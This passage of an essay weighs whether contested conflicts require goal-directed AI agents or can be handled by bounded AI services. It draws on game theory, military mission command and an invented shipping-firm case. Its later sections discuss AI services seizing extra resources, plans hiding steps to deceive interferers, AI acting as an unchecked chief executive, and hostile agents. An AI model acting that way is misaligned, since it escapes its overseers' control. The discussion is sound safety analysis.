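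Selten found no mistake in this argument but did not expect well-informed people to follow it. A sensible manager might plan to fight in the first 17 towns and yield in the last three. If the challengers in the first 17 towns believed the threat and stayed out, the chain would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of those challengers entered and met a price war, the chain would earn 41.

The argument starts from a last round that everyone can identify. (In Payne's simulated crises a known last turn made GPT-5.2 attack instead of yield, but for a similar reason: nothing would follow.) Suppose instead that nobody knows which town will be the last. Let *w* be the weight that the incumbent puts on the next round compared with the present one. It may be below 1 because the incumbent is impatient or because there may be no next round. Suppose also that challengers stay out as long as the incumbent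 has fought every entry, and that they all enter once it has yielded. When a challenger enters, fighting is worth

0 + 5*w* + 5*w*<sup>2</sup> + … = 5*w* / (1 − *w*),

and yielding is worth

2 + 2*w* + 2*w*<sup>2</sup> + … = 2 / (1 − *w*).

Fighting is worthwhile if 5*w* is at least 2, that is, if *w* is at least 0.4. This comes from putting Selten's payoffs into the general condition that Milgrom and Roberts (1982) derive in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. They add that the game has other stable outcomes, including one in which every challenger enters and the incumbent never fights. Concern for the future therefore makes deterrence possible but does not guarantee it.

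A system that counts only its current task gives later rounds a weight of 0. It compares a payoff of 0 for fighting with 2 for yielding, so it yields, and challengers who know this will enter in every town.

The incumbent does not have to look far ahead, however. If it counts the present town and the next one equally and ignores the rest, fighting brings 0 + 5 = 5 and yielding brings 2 + 2 = 4, so it fights. But this two-round window must move forward as the contest continues. If the two rounds are the last of a known series, the argument from the end applies again. Deterrence in this game thus requires the incumbent to care about the next round in every round, which is a kind of persistence, but it does not require a distant or growing ambition.

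### A small doubt

The argument from the end also assumes that challengers are certain what the incumbent wants. In *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), challengers instead think there is a small chance that the incumbent is tough, meaning that it prefers fighting to yielding even in a single town. A tough incumbent always fights, so one that yields once reveals that it is ordinary, and every later challenger will enter. An ordinary incumbent therefore has a reason to fight, so that challengers keep suspecting it is tough.

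With Selten's payoffs, a challenger stays out if the chance that the incumbent is tough exceeds (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>, where *n* is the number of towns left, including its own. If the chance is one in a thousand, the first eleven of the twenty challengers stay out, because (1/2)<sup>10</sup> is 1/1024. An ordinary incumbent can then expect a total payoff of 11 × 5 + 9 × 2 = 73. If the chance is one in ten, seventeen stay out and it can expect 91, which is what the sensible manager hoped for.

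The bluff begins to fail near the end. With three towns left and a one-in-ten chance that the incumbent is tough, the next challenger enters. An ordinary incumbent now fights with probability one-third, so the total chance of a fight is 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4. A challenger who sees a fight therefore raises its estimate that the incumbent is tough to 0.1/0.4, or one in four. At that estimate, the second-to-last challenger is indifferent between entering and staying out, and in equilibrium it stays out two times in three. The ordinary incumbent is also indifferent, because a fight costs it 2 and brings a two-thirds chance of gaining 3.

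Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result by assuming that challengers have a different doubt, namely that the incumbent may simply follow a rule, such as always fighting. In one of their examples, staying out is worth at least three-quarters as much to a challenger as an unopposed entry. If challengers initially think there is about a one in a thousand chance that the incumbent follows such a rule, an incumbent that always fights will face at most four entries, however many towns there are. If they think the chance is one in a million, it will face at most nine.

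However, a small doubt cannot replace concern for the next round. Kreps and Wilson show that if an ordinary incumbent's weight on the next round is below a certain threshold, it yields to the first entry despite the doubt. With Selten's payoffs, that threshold is again 0.4.

Reputation can also lead to damaging fights if both sides have one to protect. Kreps and Wilson studied a single challenger that can enter repeatedly and may be tough. Each side tries to outlast the other, although both are probably bluffing. With Selten's payoffs and a one-in-ten chance of each side being tough, their formulas imply that a fight breaks out 46 per cent of the time, and that about three in ten of these fights are still going on halfway through the contest. A challenger that plays only once has much less reason to fight for its reputation.

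### Sending someone else

The incumbent's owner can reply that the AI service doesn't need to care about the next town, because the owner does. The owner tells the service in advance to fight every entry, so it never compares the 0 from fighting with the 2 from giving in. The service is then the committed fighter that an ordinary incumbent in Kreps and Wilson's model only pretends to be. If the challengers know about the instruction and believe it, the service does better than an agent with a lasting goal, because it will fight in the twentieth town too. All twenty challengers stay out, and the incumbent earns the full 100.

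This idea is older than Selten's game. Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay $16,000. The buyer sends an agent whose board of directors has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. A seller who knows this must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

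Schelling distinguished this use of an agent from one in which the agent has its own stake. A motorist's threat to sue over a small accident may not be believable, but an insurance company's is, because the company has a reputation to protect in later accidents. The buyer's agent resembles an AI service with a fixed instruction, the insurer resembles a goal-directed agent that expects further rounds, and either can make a threat believable.

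Economists later applied the idea to firms, notably John Vickers in 1985 and Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd in 1987. Suppose that two firms can make a product for 10 a unit and that the price is 40 minus the total number of units they sell. If both owners aim to maximize profit, each firm makes 10 units and earns 100. Now suppose one owner hires a manager whose pay depends partly on sales. The manager wants to produce more than a profit-seeker would, and the rival, knowing this, produces less. With the best such contract, the first firm makes 15 units and earns 112.5, while the rival makes 7.5 and earns 56.25. But if both owners hire such managers, each firm makes 12 units and earns 72, less than if neither had. (Where firms compete by setting prices, owners gain from less aggressive managers instead, and both earn more.) Two governments that each instruct an AI service to be tough could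 likewise both end up worse off than if neither had.

These results all require the other side to see the instruction. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, cite Michael Katz's 1991 proof that if nobody outside can see an agent's contract, hiring the agent adds no new stable outcomes. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists*, a study of manufacturers and their distributors, finds that the advantage of delegating also disappears unless the parties can guarantee that they have no hidden side agreement. In Schelling's example of this problem, a buyer who has bet a friend $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000 seems committed, but the seller can find the friend and offer a small sum to cancel the bet.

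Deterrence may fail if challengers have even a slight chance of misreading the instruction. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, changed Kreps and Wilson's game so that the incumbent has a commitment device with small probability and chooses its own plan. Challengers see the plan with a tiny chance of error. Since most incumbents have no device, the last challenger the plan threatens will enter anyway, so a committed incumbent would rather leave that fight out. Challengers expect this and treat any sign of that fight in the plan as an error. The same reasoning removes the fight before it, and so on, until no incumbent fights. Adolph and Wolfstetter did not allow plans to fight at random, and they acknowledge that such plans might preserve some of the value of commitment.

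Koçkesen and Ok are more hopeful. In their example, a proposer offers a responder either 1 point, keeping 5, or 5 points, keeping 1. Both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder acting alone accepts the low offer. Now suppose the responder can hire an agent, and the proposer can see the agent but not the contract. The responder would have no reason to pay for an agent who would also accept the low offer, so the proposer concludes that the contract rewards refusing it and makes the high offer. This works only if the agent costs less than the 4 points the responder gains and nobody can renegotiate the contract.

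Both conditions are hard for an AI service to meet. People use such services for many ordinary reasons, so the presence of one reveals little about its instructions. A government can publish the instructions, but it can also replace them in a minute, and outsiders cannot easily check which text the system is running. An agent with its own goal has a similar problem, because its principal may be able to switch it off. Its threats are more believable than an instructed service's only to the extent that its principal cannot stop it, which is the property safety researchers most want to avoid.

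### Steps the instruction does not name

Selten's challengers can only enter or stay out, and Selten called the shops a story rather than a model of a real situation. Under contestable rules, a challenger can look for a move that isn't quite an entry, such as parking a van at the edge of town, then putting up a market stall, then renting a shed. A service instructed to fight any new shop would not respond to any of these.

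In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling called such behaviour *salami tactics*, meaning taking something in slices too thin to provoke a response. He credited their invention to a child. A child who is told not to go into the water sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades about without going any deeper, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. States do the same at borders. No government goes to war over a few drunken soldiers who wander across the line, so an intruder can call the first crossing an accident and come back with more men if nobody objects.

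A lasting goal is not a complete defence either. Suppose the challenger takes the market in ten equal slices, each costing the incumbent 0.3 a round, and the only possible response is a price war, which leaves the incumbent with 0 for that round. If the incumbent ignores the first slice, it keeps 4.7 that round. Even if it foresees that the other nine slices will follow in the next round, fighting pays only if its weight on the next round is at least 0.61. If it considers the first slice by itself, the weight must be at least 0.94. An incumbent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore fight a full entry but not a challenger that took the whole market in slices.

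A full price war is too large a response to a small entry. If the incumbent could answer a tenth of an entry with a tenth of a price war, the threshold would return to 0.4. Schelling mentions that tanks sent to control a riot could not keep people from climbing on them because the threat was too large, so their designers fitted a mildly electric bumper. An instruction can include small responses of this kind.

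A narrow instruction is sometimes an advantage. In his earlier essay, Schelling imagines negotiators who may discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars. A threat to raise some other tariff wins no concession from them, because they have no authority to consider it. But this protects their country only against threats meant to influence them, not against the other side actually raising the tariff.

### Mistaken fights

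The owner could write a broader instruction, such as "respond in proportion to anything that takes customers from our shop". Following it requires judgement, which language models can supply, but they will sometimes be wrong, for example by responding to a van that belongs to a family on holiday.

If the narrow instruction fails completely, every challenger uses an unnamed step and the incumbent earns 2 a round. If the broad one deters everybody but causes a mistaken fight with probability *f* in each round, and each such fight reduces the incumbent's payoff by *L*, the incumbent earns an average of 5 − *fL* a round. The broad instruction is therefore better when *f* is less than 3/*L*. In Selten's game *L* is at most 5, so the broad instruction is better even if it causes a mistaken fight every other round. If *L* is 300, it is better only if such fights happen less than once in a hundred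 rounds, and between nuclear powers *L* has no obvious upper limit.

President Kennedy announced a broad instruction of this kind during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any country in the western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on itself, requiring full retaliation. The policy made no exception for a small attack on a small neighbour or a missile fired without orders. Schelling thought that merely affirming the policy must have made it somewhat more likely that one explosion would start a full nuclear war.

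An agent with a standing goal needs no list of steps and can weigh each case, but it may not make fewer mistakes. It has to tell vans from challengers on the same evidence, and the concern for later rounds that makes it a good deterrent also makes it quick to fight. Suppose the incumbent sees an ambiguous step that could be a full entry. Fighting brings a net gain of 3*w*/(1 − *w*) − 2 if the step is an entry and loses 5 if it is innocent. With a weight of 0.5, the incumbent should fight only if the chance of a real entry is at least five in six. With a weight of 0.9, one in six is enough, so it would accept up to five mistaken fights for every justified one.

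A patient owner who counted the same gains and losses would write the same threshold into an instruction, so the arithmetic does not favour either answer. With an instruction, though, the owner can decide beforehand how much evidence to require, tell the challengers, and include losses that a shop's accounts leave out. For thin slices, Schelling suggested reacting unpredictably to only a few, like someone who places an occasional booby trap at random. In the example of ten slices, a challenger gains 0.1 from a slice that the incumbent ignores and loses 1 if it meets a full price war. If it considers only that slice, a one-in-eleven chance of a fight is enough to deter it. A challenger that is counting on the later slices will accept more risk.

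A standing goal works better when a challenger's steps are too new for any existing instruction to cover and too fast for the owner to write another. Salami tactics are usually slow, so the owner has time to add the van and the stall to the list. But an owner who can change the instruction to cover a new step can also change it to give way, and challengers will know that. The owner can reduce this problem by letting additions take effect at once and withdrawals only after a long delay, like the house buyer's directors who cannot meet for months. The delay also means that a fight started by mistake will take months to call off.

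## Can a series of bounded tasks replace a standing goal?

An owner who orders a service to fight every entrant delegates one part of persistence, a fixed way of responding, and keeps the others. Organisations routinely separate these parts, but step four of the argument for goal-directed agents treats persistence as a single thing, perhaps because a determined person has all the parts at once.

On a merchant ship, for example, somebody must keep watch at every hour of a voyage that may last weeks. Officers take turns, usually of four hours. Each reads the others' log entries and follows the captain's standing orders, which list reasons to wake the captain, such as fog or another ship coming too close. The list normally ends with any situation that leaves the officer in doubt. The captain can steer around a storm, but the owners choose the port where the voyage ends.

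### The parts of persistence

| Part | What it means | Does a contested conflict demand it? | Who can hold it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous operation | Something is at work at every hour | Only where an opponent can make lasting gains during a pause, as on computer networks | Shifts of people, or one run of a service after another |
| Memory | A record of past moves and what they revealed | Yes | The principal or the AI system |
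| Monitoring | Watching for changes that make the current instructions obsolete | Yes | Both, though a service may miss a change that nobody told it to look for |
| Standing policy | A response that applies until somebody withdraws it | Where a threat must be believable, or a reply must come before the principal can act | The principal writes it and the system carries it out |
| Stable aim | The same outcome counts as success from one task to the next | Yes, for the side as a whole | The principal, or a system to which the principal hands it over |
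| Authority to set new sub-goals | Permission to choose intermediate objectives that no instruction names | Somebody must have it, and the system needs it where the principal is too slow | The principal, who can lend it within limits |
| Aim without limits | An aim with no end and no preset scope | No, except perhaps where only a lead over rivals is safe | Either could, but the conflict rarely gives a reason for it |

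Memory is the easiest of these to supply. A principal can let a service keep notes for a year without giving it a year-long goal, and each new task can start with the notes from the last one.

Monitoring is harder because the principal cannot ask for alerts about events they have not thought of. A service that watches for price cuts will report only price cuts. The principal can ask a language model a broader question, such as whether anything has made the current instructions out of date, and the model can try to answer. But this has the same weakness as the ship's catch-all order to call the captain when in doubt, which works only if the officer can tell when there is reason to doubt. The models that umpired Epstein's games never answered "not sure". That is weak evidence about how well models monitor, but it is a reason to have people read the log as well.

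The stable aim that a conflict demands need not belong to the AI. Shah made this point in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, in response to the more general argument that people have goals and so will build AI systems with goals to help them. Shah somewhat agreed, but thought this showed only that the person and the AI system together should be goal-directed.

Human principals sometimes change their aims, as Washington did in the trade dispute, and a machine might be steadier. But steadiness is useful only up to a point, as Onoda's years in the jungle show.

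### Planning a few steps at a time

If the aim stays with the principal, each task needs a way to serve it without planning for the whole conflict. Engineers who control oil refineries have dealt with a version of this problem since the 1970s. A refinery may run for years, and no plan made today will fit it for that long. Their method, *receding-horizon planning*, repeats a short cycle:

1. Observe the present state.
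2. Consider possible sequences of the next few moves, and use a model to predict where each one leads.
3. Score each sequence by adding up the payoffs along the way and an estimate of how good the final state is.
4. Carry out only the first move of the best sequence.
5. Observe what happened and start again.

The end of the plan moves one step further off each time, like the horizon in front of a walker.

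Without the estimate in the third step, the planner would ignore everything after the last planned moment. It would empty the refinery's tanks to sell their contents. GPT-5.2's late nuclear strikes in Payne's games followed the same logic, since nothing after the final turn counted. An estimate of the country's condition after that turn would have given the model a reason to avoid the strikes.

Mathematicians can say how much this method loses compared with a perfect planner that looks ahead forever. The loss is at most

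2γ<sup>H</sup>ε / (1 − γ).

Here γ (gamma) is the weight on a payoff one step later compared with a payoff now, like the weight *w* in the chain-store game. *H* is the number of steps in each plan, and ε (epsilon) is the largest error in the estimate of how good a final state is.

The formula includes γ<sup>H</sup>ε because an error of ε in the estimate lies *H* steps ahead and is discounted by γ at each step. The planner may overestimate a bad plan and underestimate a good one, each by up to that amount, so one decision can lose at most 2γ<sup>H</sup>ε. The planner may make this mistake at every step, which multiplies the maximum loss by 1 + γ + γ<sup>2</sup> + …, or 1/(1 − γ).

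With γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the bound is about 24 for plans of 10 steps and about 3 for plans of 50. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the whole future is worth at most 20, so a bound of 24 guarantees nothing, while a bound of 3 is a good guarantee. The bound describes the worst case, and a planner with 10 steps will often do far better. A better estimate can also make up for a shorter plan. With ε = 0.1, the bound for 10 steps falls to 2.4.

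A good estimate of future value can give even a system with a very short horizon a reason to carry out a threat. In the chain store example, with a weight of 0.5 on the next round, the incumbent's future from that round on is worth 10 if challengers have seen it fight every entry and 4 if they have seen it yield. The owner can give a service these two numbers and ask it to plan for a single town. Fighting scores 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and yielding scores 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, so the service fights. The owner's estimates already account for the later towns, so the service plans only for the present one. If the owner had estimated that the two futures differed by less than 4, the service would have yielded.

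### When the list of moves is wrong

The bound assumes that the planner has a correct model of which moves are possible, what each move does, and what reward it yields. After a rule change, the planner no longer has such a model. The formula doesn't account for moves missing from the model, so no value of *H* can make up for them.

Rule changes are most likely to disrupt long plans. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance at each step that the opponent changes a rule. A 10-step plan then has a 60 per cent chance of finishing under the rules it started with. The 50-step plan, which has the good guarantee, has about an 8 per cent chance.

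Frequent replanning limits the damage. The planner commits to only one move at a time, so it can react to an unexpected result at the next step. In the earlier example, Blue would see that it had lost 5 points and plan again from there. But it would still consider only the same two moves for Red, and could lose points to the third again. Somebody has to add the missing move to the list and revise the estimate of how good each final state is, since a position that was strong under the old rules may be worthless under the new ones. With ε = 10, even plans of 50 steps have a bound of about 31, so the guarantee is vacuous again.

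A short planning cycle is a good substitute for a standing goal as long as the rules hold. When the rules change, its value depends on how soon somebody supplies a new model and a new estimate. A system with a standing goal also has to produce these, so any advantage it has comes from not having to wait for someone else.

### Orders that state a purpose

Armies have long had to act on orders that the enemy has made obsolete, and the Prussians of the nineteenth century were the first to build a system around the problem. The US Army's version, described in its manual ADP 6-0 (2019), is *mission command*. A commander tells subordinates the result to achieve, its purpose and any limits, and leaves the method to them. The stated purpose and desired end state are the *commander's intent*. If the situation no longer fits the order, subordinates have a duty to act within the intent without waiting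 for a new order.

Suppose a company is ordered to seize a bridge by dawn so that the brigade can cross the river, and to stay south of a certain road. When the company arrives, the bridge has been destroyed. If the commander knew only that the order was to seize the bridge, the company might spend the night guarding the ruins. Knowing the purpose, the commander can look for a ford south of the road, take it, and report. The company has then set itself a sub-goal that was not in its orders, but its mission still ends when the brigade is across.

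The method thus separates two rows of the table that the argument for goal-directed agents tends to combine, because a subordinate can have wide authority to choose sub-goals while pursuing an aim with a definite end. A principal could instruct an AI service in the same way, and language models can take such an instruction in ordinary words. In Wolfe's Arctic wargame, the model's actions did not build towards any outcome, and a clear statement of intent might have helped it.

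An intent can also fail when an opponent's move makes its parts conflict. In April 1864 General Grant asked General Sherman to break up the Confederate army in front of him and to get as far as he could into the enemy's country, destroying its resources for war. Grant left the plan to Sherman. By October Sherman held Atlanta, but the Confederate army had slipped around him and was heading for Alabama. He didn't have the troops to both chase the army and go deeper into Georgia. Only Grant, as the principal, could decide which half of the intent mattered more, so Sherman asked him for permission to march to the sea. On 2 November, after more than three weeks of telegrams, Grant told him to go.

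Mission command also depends on competence, mutual trust and shared understanding, which the manual lists among its principles. An instruction cannot contain these; officers acquire them over years of working together. A commander who does not know how a subordinate will interpret an intent has to set tighter limits, and an enemy's surprise can make each of those limits obsolete. For now, people who use AI services mostly have the same problem.

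### A shipping firm and its rival

In an invented example, a company called Northmoor carries containers between two ports and has one serious rival on the route. Its directors want to keep at least 40 per cent of the cargo for the next three years, within the law and without new borrowing. This aim is lasting, but it has a limited scope and an end date. The company uses separate AI services for pricing, legal work and network security.

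In March the rival cuts its prices by 15 per cent. The pricing service detects the loss of bookings within hours and, as its instructions allow, lowers Northmoor's prices to the minimum set by the finance director. It then asks the director whether the firm should carry cargo at a loss, and the director takes a day to decide. The delay does little harm, and nobody has to set a new kind of task, because price cuts were on the list from the start. Receding-horizon planning suits this stage well.

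In May the rival claims that a Northmoor ship damaged one of the rival's ships in a collision, and a court holds two of Northmoor's ships in port as security for the claim. The arrangement works at this stage. A human port agent telephones the company's lawyer within the hour, and the lawyer asks the legal service to draft an application to release the ships in return for a bank guarantee.

Meanwhile, the pricing service has less space to sell. It registers the missing ships, but its model does not include the lawsuit, so it follows its instructions and raises prices by 20 per cent. That would be right if demand had grown, but here it drives customers to the rival. Three days pass before a sales manager connects the customers' complaints with the court case and tells the service to go back to the old prices. Faster services would not have shortened the delay, because no one had the job of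 asking what a lawsuit meant for prices.

At two o'clock on a Sunday morning, an intruder enters the booking system and begins to change the codes that lorry drivers need to collect containers. The security service detects the changes within a minute and blocks the account, but the intruder switches to another. Only shutting down the whole booking system would stop the damage, which the service has no authority to do. It calls the duty manager, who answers after forty minutes.

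Whether the directors should have given the service authority to act alone depends on how likely the alarm is to be real and how long the manager takes to answer. Suppose that a shutdown costs £500,000, a real attack does £20,000 of damage a minute, and the chance that the alarm is real is *p*. An immediate shutdown costs £500,000 whether or not the alarm is real. Waiting 40 minutes for the manager costs nothing if the alarm is false, but £800,000 in damage plus the £500,000 shutdown if it is real, so the average cost is £1,300,000 × *p*. The service should therefore act alone if *p* is more than 500/1,300, or about 38 per cent. If the manager answered in ten minutes, the threshold would rise to 500/700, or about 71 per cent.

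The faster a principal responds, the surer a service should be before it acts alone. If the principal always answered at once, the service would have no reason to act alone. But nobody answers at once at two in the morning, so the directors could let the service close the system for up to an hour whenever it is at least 40 per cent sure. This would give it temporary authority for one emergency without transferring the aim to it.

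On Monday somebody discovers that both accounts belonged to an outside law firm, which Northmoor had given access to its files for the collision case. The legal service had a list of everyone with access, and the security service had a record of the intrusion. Both records were complete, but nobody had compared them. The directors still do not know whether the rival was behind the attack. They have to decide whether to tell the court, whether to call the police, and whether 40 per cent of the route is worth this much trouble. Answering the last question means revising the aim, so the directors should answer it.

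### The service that combines the others

After a year like this, the directors would probably want another service to read every record, break the firm's problems into tasks and assign them to the other services. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, thought this was the weakest part of Drexler's scheme. A service that can combine others to perform arbitrary tasks would need a broad understanding of the world and great skill at planning. Ngo guessed that it would also need "arbitrarily long episodes" to carry out complex plans and check on them. If such a service had goals of its own, it would already control other services it could use to pursue them.

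Ngo also doubted that difficult work divides into tasks at all. While writing the comments, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and constantly revise it, and found it hard to see how one service could hold that impression while another did the writing. Developers could train a system whose parts divide the work in ways that people do not understand, and Ngo expected such a system to be more competitive. But the word "service" would then mean very little, since each lobe of the human brain would also qualify. Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent.

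Shah replied to Ngo that broad understanding was no obstacle, because a translation service can have it. Shah agreed that an overseer with long-term goals would be dangerous, but said the point of Drexler's model is that services do not have such goals. If a service acquired them anyway, people could still monitor which services it called on for each task and limit the information that each one received. Ngo had expected Drexler to answer that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, and Shah said this was the right answer. They agreed that their real disagreement was about how well an overseer's work can be divided among such services.

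Northmoor's June attack partly supports each of them. A shared file would have been enough to expose the stolen accounts, so the work could be split into separate tasks. But someone had to think of comparing a list from a lawsuit with a record of intrusions, which was not part of either task.

In another exchange, Ngo asked whether a service with a bounded aim would seize extra resources if it saw the chance. Doing so would make it unsafe, while holding back would mean it was not pursuing its aim rationally. Shah accepted that it would seize them. The hope was that a time limit would leave no system long enough to seize a great many resources and put them to good use. This is plausible for a coordinator whose job ends tomorrow morning, but much less so for one that has three years to defend a share of the cargo.

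Receding-horizon planning could avoid the long episodes. The coordinator could oversee a three-year contest by planning one day at a time, using an estimate of how good each evening's position is. But the bound measures how far such a planner falls short of one that looks ahead forever, so a series of short plans with a small loss will collect nearly the same payoff as the far-sighted planner. It may also gather resources in much the same way if having them raises the estimate. The safety of the arrangement depends on what the estimate counts and who wrote it. If the directors score each position by cargo, cash and legal standing, and stop after three years, they still set the aim. AlphaZero learned its estimates from the results of millions of its own games. A coordinator that learned its estimates in a similar way, from the long-run profits of thousands of simulated firms, would have something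 close to an open-ended goal even if each of its plans covered a single day.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised a related concern in the comments beneath Shah's summary of Drexler. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer and passes the plan straight to other machines, with no person reading it. Dai asked what would keep the plan from including steps to deceive anyone who might interfere, or worse. Shah replied that the dangerous steps would be "one level up", in the plan and not in the service that wrote it. People can read a plan, and they can ask for one based on the ordinary sense of the request. Shah thought this made the problem easier but could not fully explain why, and agreed with Dai that the arguments were not strong enough to convince everybody. Drexler also leaves the question open, and his report's chapter on risks calls for further study of how to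 keep systems of services from behaving like agents.

The reply about reading plans depends on somebody reading them, and Ngo expected firms to stop doing so to save time. Once a chief executive cannot improve on an AI's advice, the firm has little reason to keep one, and it may end up with a single combined system instructed to maximise shareholder value. Shah thought that people would keep the important decisions for longer than that, except where speed matters most, as in surgery or some military tasks. The AI would do nearly all the thinking, and the person would check the result, as a driver follows a navigation app but looks out for closed roads. Ngo answered that the AI would then be doing as it likes while a person stands ready to stop it, with the AI as chief executive and people as the board of directors. Shah did not find this so alarming, since people have a good deal of control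 over chief executives.

A board can dismiss a chief executive only if it finds out in time what the executive has done, and Northmoor's directors learned of the June attack on a Monday. They would be in a stronger position if the coordinator's authority lapsed every evening unless they renewed it. But an instruction to maximise shareholder value has no set end point. By Ngo's account, Drexler agreed that a combined system with an aim like that would be dangerous, and thought it a more relevant threat than the others.

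## Would a side led by goal-directed AI beat people who use AI services?

A board of directors could keep firm control of its AI chief executive and still lose to a rival whose AI answers to no board. People who expect the rival to win give three reasons. Its AI could react sooner because it never waits for a person to decide, it could see further ahead, and it could pursue its aim without stopping to check what its users want. Evidence about one of these reasons often has no bearing on the others.

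### Fast tactics and slow strategy

Drexler concedes part of the argument from speed. Computers react faster than people when they launch defensive missiles or trade shares, and a force that gives up this advantage may lose. Competition will therefore tend to favour AI control of tactical actions. Strategic decisions have higher stakes and usually allow more time, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result, so quality matters more than speed. Leaders can benefit from AI's quality and still make the decisions themselves, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options.

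The system can narrow down the options without putting a single value on each, by discarding only those that are worse than another option in at least one respect and better in none. Suppose a trade ministry has three possible replies to a foreign tariff. One costs £2 billion and carries a 5 per cent risk of a wider dispute, another costs £3 billion with a 1 per cent risk, and the third costs £4 billion with a 5 per cent risk. The AI can drop the £4 billion reply, because the £2 billion reply carries the same risk at half the cost. The choice between the other two depends on how much the minister fears a wider dispute.

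A strategy developed slowly can also include fast responses. American officials have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it still provides for swift and overwhelming retaliation. But planners can prepare such responses only for events they have foreseen. For other events, Drexler suggests that a leader short of time could scan a menu of good options and make a "gut choice", or could approve a strategy that allows great flexibility in extraordinary circumstances. He writes that surprises requiring a superhumanly fast rethinking of the whole strategy "seem likely to be rare", especially if leaders have had excellent advice.

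Contestable rules put pressure on the word "rare". A rough model shows how much depends on it. Suppose an opponent changes the rules at random moments, *T* days apart on average, and people need *d* days after each change to issue new instructions. The share of the time in which their AI services work from obsolete instructions is then

1 − e<sup>−*d*/*T*</sup>.

| Average time between rule changes | People take a day to respond | People take an hour to respond |
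|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 2% | less than 0.1% |
| 2 days | 39% | 2% |
| 2 hours | nearly 100% | 39% |

How much a delay matters depends only on its length relative to the time between rule changes. If changes come months apart, as they mostly have in the trade dispute between the United States and China, a day's delay makes almost no difference. Even with a change every two days, people who choose from an AI's list of options within an hour are rarely responding to outdated rules. They fall behind only if the opponent can change the rules several times a day.

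The opponent has some control over when surprises come. If it knows the other side's leaders sleep at night, it can save up several and spring them together at midnight. But many changes of rules depend on slow human institutions. A government usually cannot join a war in two hours, and a court usually cannot rule on a new kind of blockade that quickly. In the war of June 2025, Iran took a day to answer the American strikes. Computer networks are the clearest exception.

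For such cases, Drexler's second suggestion nearly gives the AI a standing goal for as long as the emergency lasts. The remaining difference is that people decide beforehand what counts as an emergency and when it is over. An opponent can use salami tactics against that definition too.

### Preparing for a hostile agent

A hostile goal-directed agent might also appear without a rival state building it on purpose. Drexler argues that it would probably enter a world that already had equally capable AI services. Bostrom lists several "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have, such as strategic planning and hacking, but he defines them by comparison, so only one party can hold each of them at a time. An agent that is very good at hacking therefore lacks the hacking superpower if the defenders' tools are just as good.

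The defenders could also prepare in advance. In Drexler's sketch, AI systems would compete in simulations, some designing attacks and others defences. The simulations would make generous assumptions about how well the attackers' methods work, but give the defenders far larger resources. Security services would then deploy the successful defences before any threat appeared. They would also monitor what untrusted actors possess, work out the most physical harm each could do, and intervene if it rose too high.

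This partly solves the problem of the unlisted move. A limit on an actor's machines and materials holds no matter what the actor thinks of doing. It is less useful against a false legal claim or a campaign to win over an ally, which need hardly any machinery. Drexler mentions that programmers can already prove mathematically that some operating systems meet certain security guarantees. Such a proof would not have kept out Northmoor's intruder, who used valid accounts.

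The scheme also depends on what Drexler calls unopposed preparation, in which the rest of the world can gather enormous resources before the hostile agent can interfere. Two rival states cannot prepare this way. Each watches the other, and each knows that nominally defensive weapons can be used to attack, a problem Drexler acknowledges but sets aside. The scheme therefore gives some reason to expect a well-prepared world to defeat a lone agent, but it has little bearing on a war between two great powers, one of which has handed its strategy to an AI.

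### An adviser or a chief executive

In 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman gave the fullest answer to the argument from foresight in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They imagined a firm with a human chief executive, AI engineers and AI advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They expected AI to surpass people in engineering, hacking and parts of science, but they doubted the hypothesis that "in several key domains, only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful", which is close to step four.

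Barak and Edelman's short-term goals are similar to Drexler's bounded tasks because people can judge the result by itself, as they can judge a bridge design or a working program. A long-term goal, such as making a country as rich as possible over a generation, needs a strategy that nobody can assess with confidence until someone has carried it out.

An AI adviser could simulate the effects of a decision and justify its recommendation by a measurable result, such as gaining market share by selling a product at a loss. An AI chief executive might choose a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, which nobody can justify without going through an enormous tree of possible replies. The firm would have to follow the strategy without understanding it, and would see the benefits only if it kept going. Barak and Edelman doubted that a sensible board would agree to this.

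They also doubted that such strategies would be worth much. Weather forecasters with sophisticated models do far better than simple rules for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks as they look further ahead, until a forecast is no better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman expected the same in business and politics, where extra intelligence would add very little to a plan that looked far enough ahead.

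Contestable rules strengthen this argument, since every change of rules is another event that long-term planners cannot foresee. Holtzendorff's staff looked only five or six months ahead and still misjudged how the war would go.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the comparison with weather is misleading because weather stays within a limited range of states, so the effects of today's conditions eventually fade, whereas wealth and technology keep accumulating. Barak replied that simple rules best capture the predictable part of such growth and that the rest is noise in the long run. If Barak is right, a simple plan to gather resources early and keep reinvesting them could still work over decades. It would require persistence more than brilliance, and a firm, a church or a government can be as persistent as a machine.

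Chaos is also more of a problem for long-term plans than for long-term goals. An AI with an open-ended goal could use receding-horizon planning, in which it plans a short way ahead and replans as events unfold, so it would not need to foresee how the conflict would go. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore weakens the case that such an AI would win by predicting further ahead, but not the case that it would win by adjusting sooner.

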